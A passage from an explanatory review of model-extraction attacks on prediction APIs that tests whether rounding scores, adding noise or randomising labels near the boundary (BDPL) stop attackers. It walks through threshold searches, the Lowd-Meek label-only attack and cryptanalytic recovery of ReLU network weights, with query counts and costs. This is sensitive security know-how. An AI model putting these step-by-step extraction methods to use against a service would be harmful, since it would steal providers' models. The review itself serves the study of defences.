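2. They change one feature at a time and watch for a different label or score, which means that the input has moved to another leaf.
3. For a numeric feature, they keep halving the interval between two values that gave different replies, until they have located the threshold.
4. They repeat the process from each new leaf until no unexplored leaves turn up.

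Suppose two neighbouring leaves of a spam tree, separated by a question about links, have scores of 0.9312 and 0.9287. If the API rounds to three decimal places, it returns 0.931 and 0.929, so the attacker can still see that there are two leaves. If it rounds to two, it returns 0.93 for both, and the attacker can't detect the question about links.

Merging two leaves with the same label and nearly the same score does little harm to the copy in itself, but the attacker uses differences in score to find branches. If both emails in a comparison return "spam, 0.93", the attacker concludes that the feature doesn't matter at that point, and may never explore the branch on the other side. More queries don't solve this the way they do for logistic regression, because every email in either leaf returns 0.93 and there are no small variations to average out.

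The researchers tested the attack on eight trees that users had published on BigML. Six were classification trees, which predict a category, and two were regression trees, which predict a number. This version of the attack also used incomplete queries, which leave some features blank. BigML's reply described the point where the tree could go no further without a missing feature, which let the attacker trace the tree from the top down.

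| Tree | Leaves | Distinct replies | Queries | Match on test data | Effect of rounding the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 29,609 | 100% | None until two decimals |
| Email Importance | 109 | 55 | 4,081 | 99.81% | None until two decimals |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 4,013 | 100% | Severe at three or four decimals |
| GSS Survey | 159 | 113 | 2,752 | 100% | Severe at three or four decimals |
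| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 21,808 | 99.70% | Severe at three or four decimals |
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,150 | 100% | Severe at three or four decimals |
| Medical Cover (regression) | 49 | 49 | 1,788 | 100% | None |
| Bitcoin Price (regression) | 155 | 155 | 7,390 | 100% | None |

Rounding that made no difference to the attack on softmax models badly weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees. Tramèr and colleagues again give no figures for how much of each tree the attacker still recovered.

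The number of distinct replies doesn't predict which trees can still be copied after rounding. The Steak Survey tree had only 28 distinct replies for its 193 leaves, even before any extra rounding, and the attack still copied it perfectly. The attack may have kept working on the IRS tree partly because that tree predicts one of 51 classes, so two leaves with the same score often have different labels. A two-class tree with scores rounded to two decimals has at most 202 combinations of label and score, so some of the 219 leaves in the Email Spam tree would have to share a combination.

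Rounding had no effect on the extraction of regression trees because the researchers rounded only the confidence score, not the predicted number. That number was different in every leaf, so it still identified the leaf. A provider could round the prediction too, but customers would then get a less precise forecast of medical charges or the price of bitcoin, which is what they are paying for.

Refusing incomplete queries also makes the attack harder. Without them, the match on test data fell from 99.70% to 87.20% for the Email Spam tree, and the number of queries nearly doubled. For the Steak Survey tree, the match fell to 92.45%. The other trees stayed above 99%, although most took considerably more queries. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker can copy trees from labels alone, and they expected retraining to work poorly.

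Attackers can also copy a model using an API's explanations of its predictions. The attack in *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) copies interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, using explanations that show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The paper reports that rounding the confidence scores or the contributions in the explanations had no impact on the attack.

### Other tests of rounding on simple models

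In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still describe equation solving as a powerful threat to widely used simple models such as logistic regression.

A much harsher form of rounding also failed in *BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021). The target model predicted the quality of white wines, on a scale from 3 to 9, from 11 chemical measurements. It used kernel regression, which bases each prediction on how similar a wine is to those in the training data. The researchers rounded the model's answers from 16 decimals to whole numbers, which left about seven possible answers, and trained a copy on 300 of the rounded answers. They ran the test 50 times at each setting and varied how much the attacker's wines differed from the owner's. Rounding had almost the same effect as no defence.

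Rounding probably did little harm to the copy's accuracy because the answers it learned from were already far from the true quality ratings. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error with a variance of about 0.08, while the paper reports a mean squared error of 1.377 for the original model's own predictions in a related test. The copy was tested on task accuracy, so the results don't show how closely it matched the original model.

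Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, rounded the model's parameters rather than its outputs. In their setting, a customer uploads training data and may download the finished model. The service keeps one setting secret, a hyperparameter chosen before the final training that controls how strongly training penalises large weights. Finding a good value takes a lot of computing time, so a customer who can work it out from a small, cheap model can then train a large one for less money.

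Training stops when the effects of the data and the penalty on each weight cancel out. This gives one equation per weight, with the penalty setting as the only unknown, so the customer can estimate it by least squares. Where a service kept the parameters secret, Wang and Gong first recovered them by solving equations. On Amazon's service, this step took 200 prediction queries, and the whole procedure produced a model with accuracy within 1% of a normally trained one, for $0.16 instead of $1.02.

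In one test of this defence, the released model parameters were rounded to between one and five decimals. Even rounding to one decimal changed the models' test performance by less than 2%. How well rounding protected the secret hyperparameter depended on the type of penalty. For LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, the estimate of the hyperparameter was still within about 0.1% of the true value at one decimal. For ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error by about 10¹¹ on one dataset, compared with 100 for LASSO, but the error for ridge regression was much smaller to begin with because its parameters have an exact solution.

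The difference arises because solving for the ridge penalty involves dividing by the weights, which are often small, and this magnifies rounding errors as in the spam filter. Solving for the LASSO penalty involves only the signs of the weights. But a customer who downloads rounded parameters gets one fixed set of numbers per model, while a customer of a prediction API can always send another query.

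## Can an attacker recover the digits that rounding hides?

An attacker can often recover the digits that rounding hides. If the API returns 0.74, the attacker knows only that the score lies between 0.735 and 0.745. But at the exact input where the output changes from 0.73 to 0.74, the unrounded score is 0.735, to as many digits as the attacker is willing to work out. The attacker can therefore search for an input whose score is already known instead of trying to find the exact score of a chosen input.

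### Searching for a flip

In the spam filter, an email with two links scores 0.86 if the sender score x₂ is 0 and 0.57 if it is 1. Somewhere in between, the reply drops from 0.74 to 0.73. The attacker can find the place by repeatedly halving the interval:

| Query | Sender score | Reply | The flip is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.5 and 0.625 |
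| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.72 | 0.5 and 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.53125 | 0.73 | 0.5 and 0.53125 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | | | 0.5065727 and 0.5065737 |

Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of 2²⁰, or about one million. The logit at the flip is ln(0.735/0.265) = 1.020141, so the attacker has the equation 2w₁ + 0.506573w₂ + β = 1.020141. This equation has the same form as those from unrounded scores.

The filter has three unknowns, so the attacker needs three flips:

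| Links | Reply flips between | Logit at the flip | Sender score at the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.020001 | 0.106666 |
| 0 | 0.40 and 0.41 | −0.384674 | 0.376450 |
| 2 | 0.73 and 0.74 | 1.020141 | 0.506573 |

Solving these equations gives all three parameters to within 0.00001, after about 60 queries. In the least-squares example, the estimate of w₂ from twelve rounded scores was off by 0.008.

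The attacker needs flips at more than one threshold. If every equation had 1.020141 on the right-hand side, many models would fit them, differing in how steep their scores are. One flip at a second threshold is enough to identify the right one.

With more features, the attacker picks two inputs whose replies are on opposite sides of a threshold and searches along the straight line between them for the point where the reply flips. A logistic model with 10 features has 11 unknowns, so the attacker needs 11 of these points. Each takes about 20 queries to find, so the attack takes about 220 queries, compared with 11 without rounding. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, rounding raises the cost of the attack from about a tenth of a cent to about two cents. The attacker can't send all the queries in one batch, because each query in a search depends on the reply before it. But Amazon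 took about a tenth of a second per reply, so the attack would take about 22 seconds, or less if the 11 searches run in parallel.

The search also needs far fewer queries than averaging when the attacker wants many digits. Each extra decimal digit takes 100 times as many queries with least squares, but only three or four more per equation with a threshold search. The counting argument gives a minimum of 34 queries for 11 parameters at 20 bits each, so even 220 leaves room for improvement. An attacker can save queries by estimating the model roughly from a few rounded scores and starting each search close to the expected flip.

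None of these query counts depends on the rounding step, δ. An API that returns one decimal instead of two still has thresholds at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, and finding one takes the same 20 halvings. The method doesn't depend on the logistic function either. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, used the same jumps in rounded outputs to copy small ReLU networks.

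### The Lowd-Meek attack

Label-only access is the extreme case, with a single threshold at 0.5. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to search for it. Their attacker is a spammer who wants the cheapest change that gets a message past a linear filter, and who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. When features can take any value, the attack goes as follows:

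1. The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the other message, until the label changes. The feature they changed last must have a non-zero weight.
2. They halve the interval between that feature's two values until the message is almost exactly on the boundary.
3. They move the same feature by one unit, which puts the message a known distance from the boundary.
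4. For every other feature, they look for the change that brings the message back to the boundary. They keep increasing the change until the label flips, then close in by halving. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change it needs, so this gives each weight relative to the first one.

The spam filter's label flips at a sender score of 0.12 for an email with no links and 0.6533 for an email with one. One link therefore offsets 0.5333 of sender score, which is the ratio of 0.8 to 1.5. But a filter with weights of 8 and −15 and a bias of 1.8 would give exactly the same labels, so the attacker can't learn the overall scale from the labels. Their copy would label every email correctly but give the wrong confidence scores.

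Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for this attack, and at most 5,650 for any model. The average is 50 times what equation solving needs with full scores, but it costs only about 20 cents at Amazon's price. Adaptive retraining gave better copies when the attacker could make few queries, but the Lowd-Meek attack was the most efficient once there were enough queries to search along every feature.

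Later methods need fewer queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) used an algorithm that picks each query to rule out as many of the remaining models as possible. On a breast-cancer classifier, it needed 400 labels, compared with 970 for Lowd and Meek's method. On a classifier with 64 features, it needed 900 labels, costing nine cents, to recover the direction of the weights to within 0.0001. By the counting argument, any attack that gets one bit per reply would need at least about 840 labels to reach that accuracy.

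### What limits the search

The search needs inputs that the attacker can change in small steps. Images usually store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a pixel has a weight of 1, changing it by one level changes the logit by about 0.004. The search ends when the API returns 0.73 and 0.74 for two neighbouring levels, which gives the logit to within 0.004. This is much coarser than a millionth, but 13 times more precise than a single reply of 0.74. The attacker can then refine the estimate with a pixel that has a smaller weight.

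Yes/no features are harder, because the attacker can see the effect of one only with an input so close to the boundary that switching that feature alone changes the label. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their proof, they construct a classifier in which the feature can affect the label only if some of the other weights add up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether any do is a well-known hard problem called subset sum.

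This protects the parameters more than the owner, because an attacker who wants a copy with the right labels doesn't need the features that never change a label. Lowd and Meek also gave an algorithm for getting spam past a filter with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. A two-decimal score has 100 thresholds where a label has only one, so an attacker should find it easier to get close to a threshold.

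Sometimes the input varies smoothly but the score doesn't. By default, Amazon's 2016 service sorted numeric inputs into bins and gave each bin its own weight, so the score stayed flat within a bin and jumped at its edge. A search there finds the edge, but the attacker learns only that 0.735 lies between the two bins' scores. Tramèr and colleagues used searches to find the edges to a precision of 0.001, but they got the weights from unrounded scores. Their copy of a census-income model took 1,485 queries and matched the original on every tested input. With rounded scores, they would have had to use least squares or inequalities to estimate the weights.

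Decision trees are the clearest case of this, because a leaf's score never moves gradually towards a threshold. Tokens also have no in-between values, but some language-model APIs have let users add a number of their choice to a token's logit, which gives an attacker a continuous value to vary.

The server's internal precision limits how accurately an attacker can recover a score. In float32, neighbouring scores near 0.735 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the search in the first table would gain nothing after about 22 halvings. In bfloat16, the scores on either side of 0.735 are 0.734375 and 0.738281. If the server computes everything else exactly and converts only the final score, the reply flips when the exact probability passes their midpoint, 0.736328. An attacker who assumed it flipped at 0.735 would get a logit of 1.020 instead of 1.027, but could correct for this if they guessed the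 format.

Some services also give slightly different answers to the same query, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In float32, adding 2⁻²⁴ to 1 twice leaves 1, while adding the two small numbers together first gives about 1.00000012. A server that splits up its sums differently when it is busy can therefore compute a different score for the same input. If the score is close to 0.735, the rounded reply will vary between 0.73 and 0.74.

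This variation does little to stop a search if it is small. If scores vary by up to 0.000001, the reply can only be wrong when the true score is within 0.000001 of 0.735, so the search still finds the logit to within about 0.000005. Variation of 0.004, about one bfloat16 step, would be a real obstacle, and the attacker would have to repeat the queries near the flip and average the replies.

An attacker also has to know where the thresholds are. If the API truncates scores to two decimals instead of rounding them to the nearest hundredth, the reply changes from 0.73 to 0.74 at a score of 0.74, not 0.735. An attacker can easily check which method the API uses, but a service that returned "low", "medium" or "high" could keep its cut-offs secret. The attacker could then find the inputs where the reply changes, but would not know their scores. For a logistic regression, those inputs are enough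 to predict which of the three words the API would return for any input, but not the underlying probability.

Query limits protect large models better than small ones. At 1,000 queries a day, copying the 10-feature model takes less than a day, while copying a model with 10,000 parameters would take 200 days at 20 queries per parameter. But attackers can use several accounts, and a provider that monitors all its customers' queries together will raise false alarms.

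Alarms can also come late. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) tested an existing monitoring method on a spam filter, set to raise an alarm when a copy reached 60%. When the alarm went off, the copy already agreed with the filter on about 90% of test emails. Noman and colleagues still consider rate limits or query checks a promising addition to rounding, because their attack on neural networks needs millions of queries.

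### Does randomness help?

A provider might try to disrupt the search by adding fresh random noise to every score. But the attacker can send the same email n times and average the replies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the average has a typical error of 0.01/√n, or about 0.0001 after 10,000 queries, which cost $1 at Amazon's price. Averaging doesn't help against ordinary rounding, because the same email gets the same rounded score every time.

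Stochastic rounding has the same problem. It rounds each score up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. The spam filter's score of 0.7369159 would come back as 0.74 about 69% of the time and as 0.73 about 31% of the time, and the average of the replies would approach 0.7369159 as the attacker repeats the query. The typical error is 0.0046 for a single reply, 0.00046 for the average of 100 replies and 0.000046 for the average of 10,000.

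Still, with stochastic rounding an attacker needs far more queries to reach high precision. Against ordinary rounding, twenty queries found an input whose score was within 0.0000003 of 0.735. Reaching the same precision by averaging stochastically rounded replies would take more than 200 million of them.

An attacker can do better by looking for inputs whose scores are very close to a whole number of hundredths, because stochastic rounding almost always returns the same value for them. If 10,000 identical queries all return 0.74, the score is almost certainly within 0.000003 of 0.74. Averaging would take over 2 million replies to match that precision. Noman and colleagues conclude that stochastic rounding changes how many queries an attack needs but doesn't make it impossible.

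Random labels can't hide much either. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that an attacker can defeat any defence that draws its errors afresh for each query and gives the right label more than half the time on every input. The attacker repeats each query and goes with the majority. If an attack needs q labels without noise and the service returns a wrong label with probability at most ρ, then the attacker needs at most

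8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/η)

queries, where η sets the acceptable chance of failure. For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and η = 0.01, that is about 2 million. An algorithm designed for noisy labels did far better in the paper's experiment. With 40% of the labels wrong, it copied the 64-feature classifier in 36,546 queries, for $3.65. Honest customers, meanwhile, would be getting a wrong answer to two questions in five.

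Adding noise to scores involves a similar trade-off. *Marich* (2023) reports an attack on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits and added random noise to its replies. Only a large amount of noise protected the model.

Noise works better when it is concentrated on the inputs that attackers need. One defence tested in *Exploring Connections* answers each query with a slightly different linear model, drawn at random from a group that all predict well. The models give the same answers far from the decision boundary, so most customers notice nothing, but near it their answers differ from the original model's about half the time. The adaptive searches failed because they send their queries near the boundary.

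A cruder attack still worked using only the labels. The attacker sends random inputs, multiplies each one by its label (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. The sum points roughly in the direction of the weights, because inputs on the positive side tend to point that way. This took up to 10,000 queries for an error of 0.1. An error of 0.001 took about 10 million queries, which would cost $1,000 at Amazon's price. That is a much bigger increase in cost than rounding causes.

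A service can also add the same noise each time it receives the same input, for example by computing the noise from the input and a secret key or by storing its first answer, so that repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. But the attacker can change the sender score from 0.5 to 0.500001, which barely affects the true score and produces new noise. To prevent this, the service has to give similar inputs similar noise. It is then serving a slightly different model, which the attacker can copy instead.

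### Random answers near the boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed a defence that combines several of these ideas. BDPL stands for "boundary differentially private layer", an extra step between a two-class model and its users. The service returns only labels, and it randomises them only for inputs within a distance Δ of the decision boundary. For each new query, the layer does the following:

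1. It moves each feature up and down by Δ, one at a time, and checks whether the model's label changes. With 113 features this can take 226 extra predictions.
2. If no label changes, it returns the true label.
3. If one does, the query is in the sensitive zone, and the layer flips the true label with probability ½ − √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε).
4. It stores the randomised answer and returns it again if anyone repeats the query.

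The privacy parameter, ε, controls how often the layer randomly flips labels in the zone. It flips about 46% of them at ε = 0.01 and about 16% at ε = 1. The formal guarantee is that, given the answers to any two queries in the zone, the odds that their true labels match are between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 0.01 the odds are between 0.99 and 1.01, so the attacker can hardly tell whether the boundary runs between the two inputs.

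The researchers tested BDPL on a logistic regression and a small neural network, using one dataset on poisonous mushrooms and one on income. The attacker used line searches and up to 20,000 queries. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the copies' agreement with the original inside the zone fell by up to 12%, but BDPL had little effect below 5,000 queries. In three of the four tests, more than 80% of the service's answers were still correct. A version that flipped labels everywhere, tuned so that the copies were equally good overall, protected the zone 5% to 7% less well.

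These are modest gains for a service that gets up to a fifth of its answers wrong, although honest customers probably send fewer queries near the boundary than an attacker does. In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) studied a service that answers by tossing a fair coin in some region. If 20% of queries fall in that region, the service is wrong on 10% of all queries. Under their assumptions, an attacker who trains on the answers gets a copy that is also wrong on 10% of queries on average, so the defence reduces the owner's accuracy as much as the attacker's.

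Zheng and colleagues claim that BDPL hides the boundary "no matter how many queries" the attacker sends, but this doesn't follow from its guarantee, which covers pairs of queries. At ε = 0.01, an answer in the zone around the boundary is right 53.5% of the time, so a majority vote over about 800 slightly different inputs on the same side of the boundary would usually reveal the true label. Storing old answers doesn't prevent this, because no query is an exact repeat. In the experiments, the copies stopped improving by 20,000 queries at the latest, but the attacker trained on the noisy labels without trying to average them.

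An attacker may learn even more from the zone's edges. A dozen nearly identical inputs almost always get mixed labels inside the zone and always get the same label outside it, so an attacker can find both edges by binary search. For a linear model, the boundary is exactly halfway between them. With 20 halvings per edge, the attack takes about 480 queries for each point on the boundary, compared with 20 without the defence. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

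The published criticism is less conclusive than it sounds. Yan and colleagues attacked BDPL by sending each query many times, averaging the replies and solving the resulting equations. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 80% of test inputs, whether the originals were protected by BDPL or by rounding scores to two decimals. BDPL did only slightly better than rounding. Oliynyk and colleagues write in their survey that this attack "broke" BDPL. But Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, which flips 16% of labels in the zone instead of 46%, and they don't discuss BDPL's stored answers, which are supposed to make repeating a query useless. Against rounding, the attack's success must have come from solving equations rather than from repeating queries.

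*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) objects that Zheng and colleagues don't explain how an owner should choose ε, and that with many queries the copies still agreed with the original model nearly 90% of the time.

Yan and colleagues propose instead increasing the noise as a customer's queries reveal more about the model. In their tests, this kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, close to guessing for a two-class model. The service's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. They acknowledge that the method mainly slows the attack, and that it works less well for models with many features.

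## Does rounding prevent exact recovery of a neural network's weights?

Rounding stops the best-known attack on neural-network weights, even when the API returns nine decimals. One adapted attack gets around this by measuring the network differently. It copied small networks from outputs with five or more decimals, but mostly failed with fewer. Researchers have also recovered small networks from labels alone, although this took billions of queries.

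### How kinks reveal weights

Unlike logistic regression, a ReLU network has no single formula that an attacker can invert. Each hidden unit computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. When a unit switches, the output has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly.

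A network small enough to follow by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, A and B:

- A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- B = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)
- output = 3A − 2B + 0.5

Suppose the attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and gradually raises x₁:

| x₁ | Units that are on | Output | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 2 | A | 6x₁ − 2.5 | 6 | −3 |
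| Above 2 | A and B | 4x₁ + 1.5 | 4 | −9 |

Between kinks, the slopes combine the weights of all the units that are on. At a kink only one unit switches, so the change in slope comes from that unit. At x₁ = 0.5, the slopes change by 6 and −3, which are A's weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by its output weight, 3. At x₁ = 2, they change by −2 and −6, which are B's weights, 1 and 3, multiplied by its output weight, −2.

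As before, the attacker can't separate A's own weights from its output weight, but only their product matters, so the attacker can write A as max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 3) with an output weight of 1. The position of the kink gives the bias of −3, because the expression inside the brackets must be zero at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.

To find a kink, the attacker compares the output halfway between two inputs with the average of the outputs at the two ends. The outputs at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 are 0.5 and 3.5, which average 2. The output at the halfway point is 0.5, so there must be a kink between them. The attacker can then keep halving the interval to locate it, but it is faster to measure the slope on both sides and calculate where the two lines cross.

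A kink doesn't show which side of it the unit is active on. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, which is a straight line, so they have the same kink. The simplest way to find the signs is to test every combination against the API's answers. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n units, so this is impractical for wide networks, and much of the later research is about finding the signs faster. Once the attacker knows the signs, the output is a linear function of the hidden units, and the remaining weights can be found by least squares.

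### Why the 2020 attack needed 64-bit outputs

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this method to networks with several hidden layers. It treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher, which codebreakers try to recover by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate the second layer's inputs, and then attacks the second layer in the same way.

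The attack measures slopes by comparing the outputs of nearly identical inputs. Small steps make it unlikely that a second unit switches between the two queries, but they change the output very little. In the example above, raising x₁ from 0.8 to 0.800001 raises the output from 2.3 to 2.300006. Float64 can represent this change very accurately. In float32, neighbouring numbers near 2.3 are about 0.00000024 apart, so the attacker's estimate of the slope could be off by 0.24, or 4%. If the API rounds to two decimals, it returns 2.30 both times and the slope appears to be zero.

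Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make it impossible to recover the third. They therefore added a step that uses the rough copy to predict where a unit should switch, searches near that point for where the unit actually switches, and corrects the weights. This reduced the relative error in a layer from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or less.

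The largest network attacked had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, 128 hidden units, and 100,480 parameters in total. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. On any input in the tested range, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.2 million queries on a network of this size, but its copy's output could be off by more than 30. At Amazon's 2016 price, 3 million queries would cost about $300.

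The attacker had major advantages. They knew the network's architecture, could submit any real numbers as inputs, and received the raw output of a network that computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues didn't test any defences, but they wrote that adding noise, returning only labels or detecting the attack would easily stop it.

They also warned about secure inference, a set of cryptographic methods that let a customer use a model without showing the provider their data or seeing the weights. These methods protect the computation but not what the answer reveals, so a customer can still attack the model through its outputs. Rounding is also awkward here because, if only the customer can decrypt the answer, the provider has to round it inside the encrypted computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study extraction in this setting in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks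 for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

### What rounding does to the original attack

The most direct test of rounding against this attack is an MIT course project by Noman and colleagues. Their networks still computed in float64, but the API rounded the final outputs, which were raw values rather than probabilities, to multiples of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. The reported rounding errors suggest that the outputs had an average magnitude between 1 and 2.

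The original attack was tested on three small architectures, each trained three times from different random starting points. With outputs kept to 64 bits, which is effectively no rounding, the attack succeeded in eight of nine runs. It failed in all nine runs at 32 bits, or roughly nine decimal places, and again at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

At N = 32, the attack probably failed somewhere other than in its search for kinks. Its kink test tolerates an error of about 10⁻⁸, some 20 times the rounding step. But other parts of the attack rely on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, and the rounding step is almost 50 times larger than that.

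Rounding at N = 32 changes the output by about one part in ten billion on average, which would hardly affect anything users do with it. Float64 is accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶, so the change is about a million times larger than float64's own rounding noise, although Noman and colleagues describe it as smaller. A customer could detect the rounding by looking at the last digits.

Rounding the weights instead gave much less protection. The original attack still worked almost perfectly when the owner rounded the weights to 16 bits, and broke down only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights still has straight pieces and kinks, in slightly different places. If A's weight of 2 became 2.01, raising x₁ by 0.000001 would still raise the output by about 0.000006, and the attacker would see it. Rounding the output turns each slope into a staircase, so a tiny change in the input nearly always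 leaves the output the same.

### Measuring slopes over wider intervals

The attacker can still estimate the slope from rounded outputs by placing the queries farther apart. In the example network, A is on and B is off between x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 2. Queries at 0.6 and 1.9 return 1.10 and 8.90, rounded to two decimals. The output rises by 7.80 over a distance of 1.3, which gives a slope of 6. Rounding can make this estimate wrong by at most 0.01/1.3, or about 0.008.

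Noman and colleagues built their adapted attack around this idea:

1. The attacker queries a point and two others at equal distances on either side of it, and counts the rounding steps between the outer two.
2. If there are fewer than 64 steps, they make the interval four times wider. With 64 steps, the slope is accurate to about 1.6%.
3. If the middle output isn't roughly halfway between the outer ones, the interval contains a kink, so they halve it.
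4. They repeat this for every input feature and at many points along random lines.
5. Wherever the slopes differ between neighbouring points, they record the difference as a possible set of weights for one unit.
6. They group differences that point in the same direction, take the median of each group, and then work out the signs and the final layer.

The adapted attack worked against rounding that had completely stopped the original one:

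| Bits (N) | Rounding step | Approximate decimals | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 | not reported | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 5.7 | not reported | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 0.0000076 | 5.1 | not reported | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 0.000031 | 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 2.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

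The six runs used networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 units. Outputs rounded to five decimals, as BigML's were in 2016, would have been close in precision to those in the 18-bit row.

A run counted as successful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output. This is a low bar, since a copy that always answered zero would have an error of 100%. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of about 0.01%, and at 20 bits the errors were still below 10%. An error of 0.01% is still thousands of times worse than what the 2020 attack achieved with 64-bit outputs. The experiment therefore produced useful copies despite rounding to nine decimals, but not exact ones.

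The attack also needed far more queries than the 2020 attack. For a network with 80 inputs, 40 hidden units and about 3,300 parameters, it used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and produced a copy with 12% error. That is about 2,300 queries per parameter, compared with 30 in the 2020 attack. At 8 bits it used 47.8 million queries, and the error was 74%.

Its method for finding signs would also scale poorly to larger networks. It splits the units into two halves, finds the best sign combinations for each half and then tries them together. For n units, the work still grows roughly as 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 units but more than 10¹⁹ for the 128 units in the largest 2020 target. An attacker would need a faster method, but such methods exist for many networks.

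### How much rounding is enough?

Noman and colleagues say in their abstract that rounding to 18 bits or fewer is safe, but their main text gives the limit as 16 bits. The results support the lower limit, since the attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits. The rounding error quoted in the abstract for the safe range, about five parts in a million, also corresponds to 16 bits. Even at 16 bits, the attack succeeded in one of six runs.

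They recommend 8 bits, or about two decimals, to owners who can accept an average error of 0.1%. But another of their experiments contradicts this advice. They extended the attack to a network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 15 units each, and got a copy with an error of 11.4% at 8 bits. The errors at 16 and 32 bits were 12.2% and 11.7%, so going from 32 bits to 8, which makes the rounding step almost 17 million times larger, had no noticeable effect. The attack failed only at 4 bits. They ran this test on a single trained network and call it preliminary, but it shows that 8 bits doesn't always protect a network.

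The explanation for the failures at 16 bits is also doubtful. Noman and colleagues suggest that the straight pieces between kinks are too short for the attack to count enough steps. But at 16 bits, 64 steps change the output by only 0.002. A network with ten hidden units has few kinks, so most of its straight pieces should be long enough for that. The attack worked at 8 bits on the deeper network, which had 30 hidden units, even though 64 steps at that precision change the output by 0.5.

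At 16 bits, the researchers varied the number of lines, the number of points per line and the rule for grouping differences, and the error never fell below 60%. They take this as evidence of a genuine barrier, but they measured slopes the same way in every test, so the barrier may come from this attack rather than from rounding itself.

It seems possible to improve the attack by searching for two neighbouring points where the rounded output flips, as earlier attacks on simple models did, instead of counting steps. The attacker can locate both flips very precisely, and the slope is the rounding step divided by the distance between them. At two decimals, this would work on any straight piece where the output changes by at least 0.02, but it would take perhaps 40 queries per slope instead of three. Noman and colleagues didn't test this variant.

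Very coarse rounding should still make exact recovery harder for large networks. These have many more kinks, and if the output changes by less than one rounding step between two kinks, the attacker may see no flip on that piece. The largest network tested had only 40 hidden units, so the experiments don't show how much coarse rounding would protect a commercial model.

### Extraction from labels alone

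An API that returns a label with rounded scores reveals at least as much as one that returns only the label. If an attacker can recover the weights from labels alone, no amount of rounding can prevent it, and rounding can at most change how many queries the attacker needs.

An attacker can find kinks from labels because a ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a kink. The attacker finds the boundary with the same halving search as for simple models, then works out its direction on each side of a bend. Each bend is part of the surface where one unit switches. The attacker combines several bends from the same unit to get its weights, except for their scale and sign, and then moves on to the next layer.

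Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-label cryptanalytic extraction of neural network models*, reported that their attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with about 100,000 parameters. It was the first label-only attack of its kind, but its running time grew exponentially and it worked only on certain networks. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a method that they said ran in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially as networks get wider and deeper.

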